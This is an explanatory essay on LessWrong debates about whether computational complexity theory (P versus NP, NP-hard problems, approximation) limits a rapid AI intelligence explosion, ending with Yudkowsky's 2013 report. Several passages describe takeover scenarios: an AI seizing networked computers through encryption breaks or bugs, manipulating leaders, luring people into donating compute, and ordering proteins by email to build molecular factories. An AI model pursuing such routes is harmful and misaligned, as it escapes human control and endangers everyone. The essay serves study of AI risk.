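# Replies to JoshuaZ's computational-complexity argument against a rapid intelligence explosion

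## JoshuaZ's argument and the complexity theory it rests on

Between 2010 and 2013, a commenter called JoshuaZ argued on LessWrong, an internet forum where the future of AI was a major topic, that a very fast, self-driven rise in machine intelligence was less likely than many people there supposed. He based his argument on computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Other commenters replied, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and an AI theorist who thought such a rise likely.

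LessWrong users called a rapid intelligence explosion FOOM. In this scenario, an AI that is good at programming rewrites its own program, the rewritten AI is better at programming, and the cycle repeats faster than people can follow. Yudkowsky wrote of "a fast, local increase in capability", where "local" means inside one system rather than across a whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson took the sceptical side when he debated the prospect with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, described the end state as an AI able to influence the world "with arbitrarily large strength and subtlety". In the versions JoshuaZ disputed, the AI takes control of everything within its reach in hours, or at most weeks.

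### How complexity theorists measure difficulty

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. One particular list of cities is an *instance* of the problem. The crude approach is to try every tour. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 tours, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years to try them all. With 21 cities, it would need nearly forty years.

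A well-known exact method from the 1960s takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2^n for n cities, which is far better than trying every tour but still far too slow for long lists. At a billion steps a second, a method that needs 2^n steps takes about 13 days when n is 50, and about 4 × 10^13 years, some three thousand times the age of the universe, when n is 100. A machine a million times faster adds only about 20 to the n it can handle in the same time, because a million is about 2^20. By contrast, a method that needs n^3 steps takes a thousandth of a second for n = 100 at a billion steps a second, and a machine a million times faster can handle an n a hundred times larger in the same time.

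Complexity theorists distinguish running times bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n^2 or n^3, from those that grow faster. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem can be phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up the lengths of its legs.

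Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. In *P vs. NP for Dummies* (2010), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson framed it as whether trying exponentially many possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best that any algorithm can do. Most specialists expect that it is, and so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP because, as Aaronson explained, the NP-complete problems are re-encodings of each other. The yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, and finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and the graph colouring problem is to decide whether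 a given number of colours is enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is easy with two colours but NP-complete with three.

These labels describe only how the difficulty of a whole problem grows with input size, so no single list of cities is NP-hard. They usually concern the worst case, the time needed on the hardest instances of a given size, but a user may care more about the average case, the time needed on typical ones. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern points out that the sorting method quicksort has a worse worst case than merge sort but is usually faster. He also notes that people have solved travelling salesman instances of up to 85,900 cities. A method that takes 2^n steps for n cities could not have solved the largest of these, because 2^85,900 has almost 26,000 digits.

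The labels are also asymptotic bounds, which describe how running time grows as inputs become large and ignore constant factors. A method that takes 5n^2 steps and one that takes 5,000,000n^2 steps count as equally good, though one may finish in a second and the other in eleven days. The labels also apply to exact answers. An approximation algorithm is a fast method guaranteed to come within a stated factor of the best solution; for ordinary distances, one from 1976 never returns a tour more than one and a half times as long as the shortest. A heuristic usually works well in practice but has no guarantee.

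Aaronson acknowledged that the definition of a "fast" algorithm is largely a convention. The definition could also include algorithms that use randomness, run on a quantum computer, or work only on most inputs, and these alternatives suit many applications better. Much of the disagreement over JoshuaZ's argument is about which definition suits an AI trying to improve itself.

### From hard problems to a slower FOOM

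JoshuaZ gave the fullest version of his case in a comment under XiXiDu's post *What To Do* (2011). On 24 April 2011, the mathematical physicist John Baez had explained on his blog why he was working on environmental problems rather than friendly AI, the effort to ensure that a very powerful AI has goals people can live with. XiXiDu suspected that Baez and others who understood the arguments for friendly AI but chose other work were rationalising. JoshuaZ replied that they might honestly assign different probabilities, and offered complexity theory as a neglected reason to assign lower ones.

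JoshuaZ began by saying he thought many FOOM stories assume massive improvement in software, not only in hardware. That seems a fair judgement of what people on the forum believed. An AI can rewrite code at its own speed, but new chips have to be made in a factory, so a FOOM that takes only hours has to rely on better software. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* lists three ways a FOOM might fail to happen, and credits JoshuaZ for help with the list: a limit on programming efficiency, a limit on hardware, and the destruction of humanity beforehand.

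He next claimed that self-improvement runs into NP-hard problems. Circuit design involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, and memory management involves graph colouring. In the memory graph, each point is a piece of data, a line joins two points if the program needs both pieces at the same time, and the colours stand for storage slots. JoshuaZ argued that an AI trying to design better chips or use memory more efficiently would keep meeting such problems, and so might quickly reach diminishing returns.

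Theorists have proved that the general forms of these problems are NP-hard. The claim that no fast exact method exists for them is a conjecture, equivalent to P ≠ NP. JoshuaZ wanted a stronger assumption. He wrote of P, NP, coNP (where a computer can quickly check a "no"), PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and EXP (problems solvable in exponential time) being distinct "in a strong sense". Of all the separations among these five classes, theorists have proved only that P differs from EXP. He also appealed to the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If it is true, several practical NP-complete problems, including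 graph colouring, also require exponential time.

Even this strong conjecture leaves room for better software, because it does not fix the size of c. If a method that takes 2^(n/2) steps replaces one that takes 2^n, growth is still exponential, but the 13 days once needed for n = 50 are now enough for n = 100. The better program adds 50 to the size within reach, whereas the machine a million times faster added 20. If the hypothesis is true, such gains must eventually run out, but it does not show that they had run out by 2011 or that an AI would exhaust them early. The step from exponential growth to *quickly* diminishing returns therefore requires a judgement about AI that complexity theory alone does not supply.

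JoshuaZ made a separate argument about routines that are not computationally hard. He said that for several basic operations that programs use constantly, the known algorithms are already close to the best possible, so an AI could not gain much by rewriting them. He named greatest common divisors and linear programming (choosing quantities to maximise a total under linear constraints), and later in the same thread added multiplication and determinants.

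This argument holds up better for some routines than for others. Reading two n-digit numbers takes about n steps, and the fastest known methods for multiplying them or finding their greatest common divisor take longer only by factors that grow with the logarithm of n. For these two problems, the argument is as solid as JoshuaZ said, at least for growth rates. For multiplication, he relied on limits to speeding up the fast Fourier transform, the technique behind the fast methods. Such limits have been proved only for restricted kinds of computation, but he did not need them, because the time required to read the input is enough to support his point.

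The argument is less clear for determinants. A determinant is a number computed from an n × n matrix, a square table of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n^3 operations, the best one known in 2011 took slightly fewer than n^2.4, and no method can take fewer than about n^2, because there are n^2 entries to read. JoshuaZ saw little room for improvement between 2.4 and 2. But he granted that nobody used the n^2.4 method, because its constant factor is so large that, by his rough guess, it would be faster only for matrices with around a billion rows. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, the ordinary method takes about 10,000 times as many operations as the n^2 minimum, ignoring constant factors. He reported that most people who had thought about it did not expect anyone to reach that minimum, but this is also a conjecture. He warned that linear programming was more complicated than his summary,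 and researchers later found faster methods for both linear programming and matrix multiplication.

A faster algorithm for greatest common divisors would speed up any program that spends its time computing them. JoshuaZ assumed that a self-improving AI would depend on operations of this kind, but no theorem addresses whether it would.

Together, the two arguments limit how much an AI can gain from better software, because the easy routines have little room left to improve and the hard problems resist large improvements. JoshuaZ concluded that an AI on an ordinary computer would have to improve its hardware as well as its software, and hardware is slow to get. The AI would need either molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) or many cooperative humans with access to chip factories. He added that better versions of the same type of chip also bring diminishing returns,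 and that designing them involves the same NP-hard problems.

JoshuaZ himself raised the possibility that an AI could take over existing computers. Encryption in use at the time did not rest on NP-complete problems, so an AI might break it even if P ≠ NP held in the strongest sense. It might also exploit a programming mistake and get in without breaking the encryption. He accepted that an AI in control of a large share of the world's connected machines would probably become very powerful very quickly, regardless of any limits complexity theory places on algorithms. But he argued that a FOOM that depends on such a takeover deserves a lower probability because it requires an additional step to succeed.

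### How much he claimed, and the ways out he saw

JoshuaZ claimed only that a strong form of P ≠ NP made a FOOM "much less likely". Elsewhere he called for more research on the question and denied having a decisive case. He agreed that there was probably a lot of room above human ability and disputed only that an AI would cover the distance in hours or weeks. Even a low ceiling on an AI's ability might not be much comfort. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* describes a hypothetical computer that starts at 10^20 operations a second and hits a hard limit at 10^25, with the numbers offered purely as illustration. This computer falls far short of a full FOOM but might still take over every car, satellite and factory that can receive a signal.

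He also raised many of the objections to his own argument. Almost all the important boundaries in complexity theory are conjectures, and he wrote that an intelligence explosion might be quite easy if P = NP in a practical way. He said he would sleep better once somebody had proved that P ≠ NP.

A proof that P and NP differ might not be enough, because the classes ignore constants and some differences in growth rate. Even if P and NP differ, a method for NP-complete problems could run in *almost* polynomial time with a small constant. Nobody knows of such a method, but it might take, for example, n^(log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2. This is not a polynomial, because the exponent grows without limit, but the exponent stays at 6 or below for every input of up to 2^64 symbols, which is more than two billion gigabytes even at one bit per symbol. On any input an AI was likely to meet,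 the method would therefore behave much like a polynomial-time one.

Quantum computers worried him more. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and theorists have not even been able to show that it lies inside NP. JoshuaZ was substantially less sure that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly than that ordinary computers cannot. He advised against running an AI on a quantum computer if practical ones arrived. He also mentioned stranger possibilities, such as computing with closed loops in time, which Aaronson had shown would make every problem in PSPACE quick to solve. He set these aside because an AI with that kind of technology would already have gone FOOM or be about to.

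JoshuaZ warned more than once that he might be overrating the importance of complexity theory, because it was close to his field and people like their own knowledge to be useful. He credited another commenter, cousin_it, with what he called the most mundane way his argument could fail: an AI has to solve only the instances that arise in the real world, and those may be much easier than the worst case.

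## The replies of 2010 and 2011: easy instances, approximation and faster research

cousin_it's point about easy instances dates from 2010, when he replied to JoshuaZ in the comments on *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*. In the post itself Mass_Driver, its author, had given further reasons to fear even an AI that hits its limits early. It might predict political leaders well enough to steer them, and the operating systems of 2010 could not keep out even casual vandals. If it seized computers and factories as it grew, it would also tend to pull away from its rivals, so a small early lead could become permanent.

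This is a good argument about how much harm a limited AI could do, but it does not answer JoshuaZ's doubts about speed. Better software makes better use of each operation but does not increase the number of operations a machine can perform, so the AI in Mass_Driver's illustration would need a hundred thousand times as much hardware to reach its limit. It would have to build that hardware or take it from other people, and JoshuaZ thought that building it would be slow and that success in taking it was uncertain.

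### Real instances and the worst case

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, thought it "silly" to worry about a software limit. He accepted that software must stop improving eventually, but expected this to happen far above human ability in every domain that matters. JoshuaZ asked how he could know that, and set out his case about NP-hard problems. cousin_it pointed out that an AI designing hardware can look for regularities in the instances that arise, so it does not need a method that works on every instance. People seem to do the same. A strong chess player cannot easily transfer the skill to other chess-like games, presumably because much of it is specific to chess.

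JoshuaZ agreed at once. He later returned to the thread after coming across a technical paper on the average difficulty of NP-hard problems. He admitted that he could not follow all of it, but he understood it to show that most instances of natural NP-complete problems are easier than the worst case, unless NP-complete problems are easy anyway. He wrote that "these issues undermine the arguments I gave for software barriers to FOOM".

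He probably conceded too much about random instances. Theorists have shown that if one standard method could prove typical instances as hard as the worst ones, this would have consequences that most of them reject. That limits what they can prove, but typical instances may still be hard. Random 3-SAT instances with about 4.3 conditions per variable are notoriously difficult for known methods. Encryption also depends on randomly generated problems being hard.

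cousin_it's own point is about structured instances, and one of JoshuaZ's examples supports it rather well. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, has to fit a program's variables into a few fast storage slots, which is a graph colouring problem. In the mid-2000s computer scientists noticed what happens if the compiler first rewrites the program so that each variable gets its value in only one place. The resulting graphs all belong to a special class, and a fast method colours any graph in that class with the fewest possible colours. The compiler still has to decide which variables to move to slower memory when the slots run out, and that problem remains NP-hard. So the regularity removes part of the difficulty.

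The exchange ended with JoshuaZ's concession, but he was still making the argument in 2011, with cousin_it's objection added as a caveat.

JoshuaZ also conceded a point about easy problems. He had told Tyler that linear programming was already close to its theoretical optimum. Gwern asked why, in that case, it had become so much faster over the previous few decades. JoshuaZ replied that he had been imprecise, and that programmers had drastically cut the constant factors. He called this potentially dangerous, since an AI might find large speedups of the same type without improving any growth rate. He thought computing greatest common divisors was a better example, because its constant factors could not be reduced much further.

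### Christiano and the bet on P versus NP

Later in 2010 JoshuaZ argued against another sceptic, whose LessWrong post claimed that each doubling of computing power brings the same gain in capability, so that even exponential growth in hardware produces only steady progress. JoshuaZ objected that new algorithms can do far more than new hardware. In 1977 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest had estimated that splitting a certain 129-digit number into its prime factors would take, by JoshuaZ's account, around 10^15 years. A team factored it in 1994, using a method invented after Rivest made his estimate. In the same comment JoshuaZ wrote that most of the probability he gave to a FOOM came from the possibility that P = NP is true in a practical way. The post's author answered that factoring is usually a small part of some larger task, and that if a step takes 5% of the time, even an infinite speedup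 of that step gains only about 5%. But he granted that a constructive proof of P = NP would defeat his argument.

Elsewhere in the thread, JoshuaZ gave 97% to P ≠ NP, about 1% to P = NP being provable from the standard axioms of mathematics, and about 2% to those axioms being unable to decide the question. Most of the 2% covered the case where no fast algorithm exists but nobody can prove it, so he gave little more than 1% to the existence of a fast algorithm. If more than half of his probability of a FOOM depended on such an algorithm, the total cannot have been much above 2%. He may not have meant a figure that low, because he added in a note to his remark about FOOM that cousin_it had persuaded him that P ≠ NP might be a much weaker barrier than he had thought.

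Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, was even surer that P ≠ NP, and said he would bet his life against a dollar on it. But he did not think this made a FOOM difficult. He thought the computers of the day could run a program capable of one, and that the only uncertainty was how likely people were to stumble on it. He offered to defend this claim against anyone who doubted it. JoshuaZ did not take up the offer, so they never debated their main disagreement.

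Christiano thought that a smart person with a quadratic-time method for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, could gain a dominant influence over society within weeks. They could use it, for example, to search for short programs that behave in a desired way. JoshuaZ objected that general questions about the behaviour of programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them. That is true of programs that may run forever, but Christiano was right that such a search is possible. Whether any program of at most 10,000 symbols passes a given list of tests within a million steps is a question in NP, so a fast method for SAT would answer it. Christiano's example also shows why P = NP would matter so much to a self-improving AI, which could search directly for better versions of its own parts as long as it could write down the tests.

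JoshuaZ asked whether Christiano would make an actual bet, and Christiano proposed terms. If a proof of P ≠ NP won general acceptance, JoshuaZ would pay $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, or one cent on average. If an algorithm provably solved 3-SAT with n variables in time proportional to n^4 or less, Christiano would pay $1,000,000.

In money terms, the bet favours JoshuaZ unless the algorithm is less than a hundred-millionth as likely as the accepted proof. Christiano put his own probability at about one in a million, which meant he would pay out a dollar on average and receive at most a cent. If JoshuaZ assigned even a thousandth of his 1% to an algorithm that fast, his expected gain was about $10. Christiano still had a reason to offer the bet, because he expected to stop caring about a million dollars if such an algorithm appeared. In another comment he admitted that he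 had been overconfident. He wrote that the chance that he and most computer scientists were completely wrong about the subject was small, but probably not as small as one in a million.

JoshuaZ asked for two changes. He could not afford the original stake, so he proposed to pay $1,000 with a probability of one in 100,000, which still has an expected value of one cent. He also wanted a higher exponent, because the best known methods for some problems in P are slower than n^4. He later said he would accept the bet with n^7. Christiano did not answer in the thread, and there is no sign that they ever agreed. With 1,000 variables and a billion steps a second, n^4 steps take about 17 minutes and n^7 steps take about 32,000 years, so JoshuaZ could have won the revised bet with an algorithm far too slow for the FOOM he had in mind.

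In the same thread, JoshuaZ and another commenter, apparently Christiano again, disagreed about the board game Go. JoshuaZ had named Go as a natural problem outside P, since deciding which side can force a win on a board of any size takes exponential time. The commenter replied that a player only has to beat the opponent at hand. JoshuaZ took this to be about a single fixed game, which is trivially easy in complexity theory because its input doesn't grow, and the two misunderstood each other from then on. Theorists have proved the exponential bound for Go under some versions of the rules, whereas the bounds for NP-complete problems are conjectures. But the reply deserved a better answer, because even this proved bound doesn't limit how well a program can play against people.

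### Near-optimal answers

In April 2011, in the comments on *What To Do*, a commenter whom JoshuaZ calls Roy questioned whether P ≠ NP limits self-improvement at all. He argued that someone improving a design, unlike someone breaking a code, often doesn't need the one exact answer and is happy to get close to the best one, or just to do much better than people's earlier guesses. JoshuaZ replied that for some problems, especially those about graphs, getting close to the optimum is as hard as reaching it. Later in the thread he added that some approximation algorithms from the 1970s are already the best possible if P ≠ NP. He took this as a sign that researchers quickly run out of possible improvements even when they settle for approximate answers.

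He was right about graph colouring. The trivial method of giving each of a graph's n points its own colour uses at most n times the minimum number of colours. If P ≠ NP, then for any exponent below 1, such as 0.99, no fast algorithm can guarantee to stay within n^0.99 times the minimum on all large graphs. For a million points, n^0.99 is about 870,000. This result is asymptotic and does not fix the factor for graphs of any particular size, but it leaves little hope of a useful guarantee.

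The travelling salesman problem is easier to approximate when the cities lie on a flat map and the distances are straight lines. Since 1996, computer scientists have had polynomial-time algorithms for this version that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, although the running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks. Planning a drill's path over a circuit board is close to this version. So JoshuaZ's claim holds for one of his two main examples but fails for an important form of the other.

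Even for colouring, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every graph. A heuristic could still do well on the graphs that engineers encounter. These results therefore don't rule out meeting Roy's most modest standard, which was to beat people's earlier guesses. JoshuaZ did not discuss that standard, and Roy did not press the point.

JoshuaZ could have used good approximations to support his own argument. A travelling salesman heuristic from 1973 typically finds tours about 2% longer than the shortest, so a perfect method would save a drill only about 2% of its travel. Under *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a commenter called Perplexed had made the related point that finding the best solution in a search space a thousand times larger does not mean finding a solution a thousand times better. Where engineers already have a good heuristic, an AI has little left to gain, whatever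 the complexity class of the problem. This seems a sounder argument for diminishing returns than P ≠ NP. But it applies only to tasks that people have already turned into precise optimisation problems, which excludes inventing a new type of chip or a new learning method.

### Half a million hours of research

The most substantial reply of 2011 came in the same thread, apparently from Carl Shulman, who had written a 2009 paper on arms control and intelligence explosions. He argued that over five decades researchers had made many intractable problems tractable and sped up others by orders of magnitude, often through mathematical ideas that did not depend on better computers. He added that AI systems still lacked a great many human skills, so they could improve a great deal without beating any near-optimal algorithm. He also thought humans were unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible,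 since they were the first species on Earth clever enough to build a civilisation.

JoshuaZ strongly agreed that many problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, had turned out to be in P when nobody would have placed them there earlier. But he thought this did not show that an AI could make such gains in hours or weeks.

Shulman replied that the field of AI was about half a million hours old, or 57 years, and that computer elements can operate a million times faster than people. At that speed, half a million hours pass in half an hour. But one AI would have to do the work of the whole field. If a thousand researchers had each worked 2,000 hours a year for 57 years, they would have put in 114 million hours, which a single AI thinking a million times faster would need nearly five days to match. This fits Shulman's own conclusion that gains comparable to the whole history of AI might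 take "a few hours or weeks".

The calculation depends heavily on the millionfold speed, which Shulman assumed only if the AI had a lot of hardware relative to the size of its program. A commenter under *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* had put the human brain at around 10^15 operations a second. An AI that needed as much computation as a brain would have to run at 10^21 operations a second to think a million times faster, several hundred thousand times the speed of the fastest supercomputer in April 2011. Shulman did consider an AI short of hardware, with a bloated program filling whole server farms, but he expected the shortage to be brief because the AI could make its program more efficient and better machines would soon arrive. He also limited the claim to discoveries that had been held up by researchers' thinking rather than by computing power; faster thought does not shorten an experiment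 that already occupies the whole machine for a week.

JoshuaZ did not dispute the speed, but replied that the best possible factoring algorithms might be about as fast as the existing ones. Thousands of hours of extra research might then yield only a very difficult proof of this. His reply is fair for any problem where known methods are close to the optimum. Nobody knows whether that is true of factoring, since no one has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

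Shulman accepted that some problems would turn out this way but saw no reason to expect it of most problems, weighted by practical importance. He asked whether there was much reason to think the algorithms behind human skills were near optimal. JoshuaZ thought they were not, citing the limited number of relationships a person can keep track of and people's habit of overestimating how well others can read their thoughts. But he doubted these skills mattered, because an AI that recognised faces faster and with fewer resources would be no closer to a FOOM.

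Face recognition was a convenient example for JoshuaZ, but Shulman had talked about strategy and social manipulation, and the most relevant human skill is surely research. The people who design chips and algorithms use the same abilities that JoshuaZ had just agreed were far from optimal. If an AI could improve on those, it might progress faster even if every NP-hard problem stayed as hard as before. JoshuaZ could still have answered that better researchers also run out of things to discover, but his agreement about human skills weakened his argument more than he acknowledged.

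The thread then turned to chess. Shulman had observed that steady gains in chess rating produce an exponential fall in the number of people who can compete, and JoshuaZ called this an artefact of the rating system. His objection had some merit, because every extra 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the expected odds by ten. But Shulman noted that sceptics used the same scale to argue that exponential growth in hardware had produced only linear gains in chess. The ratings cannot establish whether or not returns diminish, and the exchange ended with commenters debating what a rating measures.

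### Inductive inference and unused hardware

Tyler also returned to the argument in April 2011, this time arguing that the central technical problem of machine intelligence is inductive inference, or finding patterns in data and using them to predict what comes next. Nobody was close to an optimal solution, so limits on factoring or colouring seemed irrelevant to him. He treated induction as much the same task as data compression, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits.

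JoshuaZ objected that prediction takes time as well as insight. He described a sequence whose nth term is found by taking the nth value of an extremely fast-growing function, finding the prime at that position in the list of primes, and recording that prime's remainder on division by 3. A very short program can define the sequence, so it compresses extremely well, but no computer could work out more than the first few terms. Tyler found this obvious, and said that a good compressor has to use time and memory sensibly anyway.

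Tyler then tried to estimate the room for improvement. He guessed that the brain spends about 80% of its resources on induction. From the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large sample of Wikipedia, he guessed that a perfect compressor would do about 25% better than the current champion. He knew this margin sounded small, but he compared it with Go, where players estimate that a perfect player would be only two ranks above the best humans, and argued that the gap would look much wider on a larger board. A harder text might likewise show compressors to be further from perfect. No algorithm can calculate, for files in general, the length of the shortest program that produces a given file, so both the 25% figure and the larger gap he expected elsewhere were guesses.

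Another commenter doubted that Tyler could know what the central problem was before anyone had built a thinking machine. He wrote that AI researchers had a theory but no working machine, whereas the ancient Chinese had flown paper planes without a theory of flight.

Tyler's other argument was that people already had more hardware than they knew how to use, which some called a "hardware overhang", so better software alone could greatly improve an AI. JoshuaZ took him to mean the idle time on personal computers, and said an AI could not gain access to most of it unless something had already gone badly wrong. Tyler pointed out that Google had persuaded many people to donate spare computing time, and that a clever AI could offer better bait. JoshuaZ returned to his point that needing other people's machines makes a FOOM less likely. This did not address the possibility that much better software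 could run on the hardware an AI already had, which was closer to Tyler's original claim. JoshuaZ had said in 2010 that the best argument against a software barrier was hardware good enough to make software limits unimportant.

The two debated again that year in a thread about how seriously to take an intelligence explosion as a global risk. JoshuaZ now argued that many forms of induction are NP-hard, so his limits applied to Tyler's central problem as well. His claim about induction is correct for the worst case. Theorists showed in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with only three units can fit a given set of examples exactly. Engineers still train far larger networks, because they need only a good fit to the data they have, not a perfect fit to every possible dataset. The objections of cousin_it and Roy both apply here.

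JoshuaZ also suggested that faster factoring might be more useful than better induction to an AI with some internet access. Tyler replied that a powerful induction engine could solve factoring and a huge number of other problems, but he gave no reason for this claim. An engine that could factor large numbers quickly would amount to a fast factoring algorithm, so if no such algorithm exists, no induction engine could do it.

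Tyler and JoshuaZ ended by discussing scientific progress rather than algorithms. Tyler said that scientific progress reinforces itself and speeds up as the number of scientists grows, with no hard limit on that number. JoshuaZ replied that some universities now had more scientists than had worked there at any time in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations did not keep appearing. Tyler thought the returns on research could not have fallen that far, since society was still willing to pay many scientists decent salaries.

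## Yudkowsky in 2013: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics and the dispute over NP-hard problems

The commenters of 2010 and 2011 had argued about particular problems without a general account of when self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls. Yudkowsky tried to start one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The report, about 40,000 words long, centers on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI can improve itself by using the intelligence it has already gained.

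### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The average number of neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability, and each unit gained in one round adds k units in the next. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total never reaches 2. If k is 1.5, the gains are 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on, and the total passes 100 in the tenth round and 6,000 in the twentieth.

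The length of a round matters as much as k. In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of them emerged after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. Ten rounds of AI improvement would take 15 years if each required a new generation of chips every 18 months, but ten hours if the AI could rewrite its program in an hour. Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose short rounds. He noted that an investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour is far better than one that grows a hundredfold in a year. The hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

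JoshuaZ thought software improvements would soon run short and leave the AI waiting for hardware, while Yudkowsky thought k would stay well above 1 through software improvements and whatever hardware the AI could quickly rent, buy or steal.

The scenario closest to JoshuaZ's argument in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is the "intelligence fizzle". Its premise is that most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in performance, so an AI that puts in w units of work gets only log(w) back. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Adding that to the work raises the return to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001. Exact methods that take 2^n steps also give logarithmic returns.

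"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" never mentions NP, P versus NP or JoshuaZ. Yudkowsky did discuss Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and remarked that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. He also rejected Matt Mahoney's definition of self-improvement as an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In an isolated program, Kolmogorov complexity can grow only logarithmically with time. Yudkowsky objected that an AI can invent powerful technologies without meeting the definition.

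Yudkowsky was fairly sure he had heard people argue that cognitive gains always need exponentially more hardware, but he had kept no references and asked readers to send some. He also knew of nobody who had defended a fizzle seriously and at length. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore can't count as a reply to JoshuaZ. JoshuaZ had also predicted a slower rise, not a fizzle.

### Brains, chess and researchers

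Yudkowsky relied most on human evolution. He gave about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years for the next step, to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

Yudkowsky granted that the time evolution took might be a misleading guide, because selection for intelligence probably grew stronger along the way, but he thought the distortion was limited. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. With a 3% advantage, the chance is about 6%, and the spread takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If later mutations had each brought only a tiny benefit, evolution would have made almost no progress.

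Yudkowsky made a related argument from brain size. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy without losing ability. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

This is good evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is weaker against JoshuaZ, whose limits could begin well above the human level. It also depends on how one measures intelligence, because the fossil record gives no scale for judging whether two gains were equally large. Yudkowsky would answer that people have no reason to expect the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. That seems right, but JoshuaZ placed the barrier at whatever point the AI runs out of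 better algorithms.

Chess is a more direct test of how much software can add. Yudkowsky accepted that exponentially more computing power brings only a linear gain in rating if the program stays the same, but programs also improve. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on a desktop processor doing 2.4 billion operations a second. That difference in rating implies odds of about 18 to 1 in Deep Rybka 3's favor, with a fifth of the computing power.

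The ratings come from different sets of opponents, so the gap is only approximate. If anything, the hardware comparison understates Deep Blue's computing power, because it leaves out the special-purpose chess chips that did most of its searching. Chess, like Go, has a proved exponential bound on perfect play, but programmers still made very large improvements in practical play. Those improvements took about a decade, though, while JoshuaZ's doubt was about improvement over hours and weeks.

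To shorten a decade to weeks, an AI would have to do research much faster than people do. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and Yudkowsky estimated that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than a human's. At that speed, an AI could do as much thinking in about 21 hours as a human could in the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing. He thought faster researchers would speed up progress more than additional researchers would, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

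A millionfold speedup helps little against an exponential problem. Fast processors also have no advantage over many slow ones for brute force, since a million computers can try a million tours at once. The advantage of fast processors is in finding new methods. This supports Shulman's point about half a million hours of research but has the same weakness. Yudkowsky agreed that physicists who thought faster would still have to wait for their particle accelerators. He no longer expected raw hardware speed to be a key factor, and put more weight on better algorithms.

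Yudkowsky also thought human civilisation was a weaker competitor than its size suggests. Multiplying seven billion people by a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed gives about 10^26 operations a second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know and have to share their ideas through speech and writing. Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakened the example substantially. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to the relevant research. If so, an AI on modest hardware might overtake human researchers, but this doesn't show how much further improvement either would find.

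### Whether protein folding is NP-hard

Yudkowsky's report contains an answer to JoshuaZ's point about slow chip factories. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI first improves its software, then learns to predict how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. The AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and soon has much faster processors. If predicting or designing proteins is intractable, the AI can't get faster processors this way.

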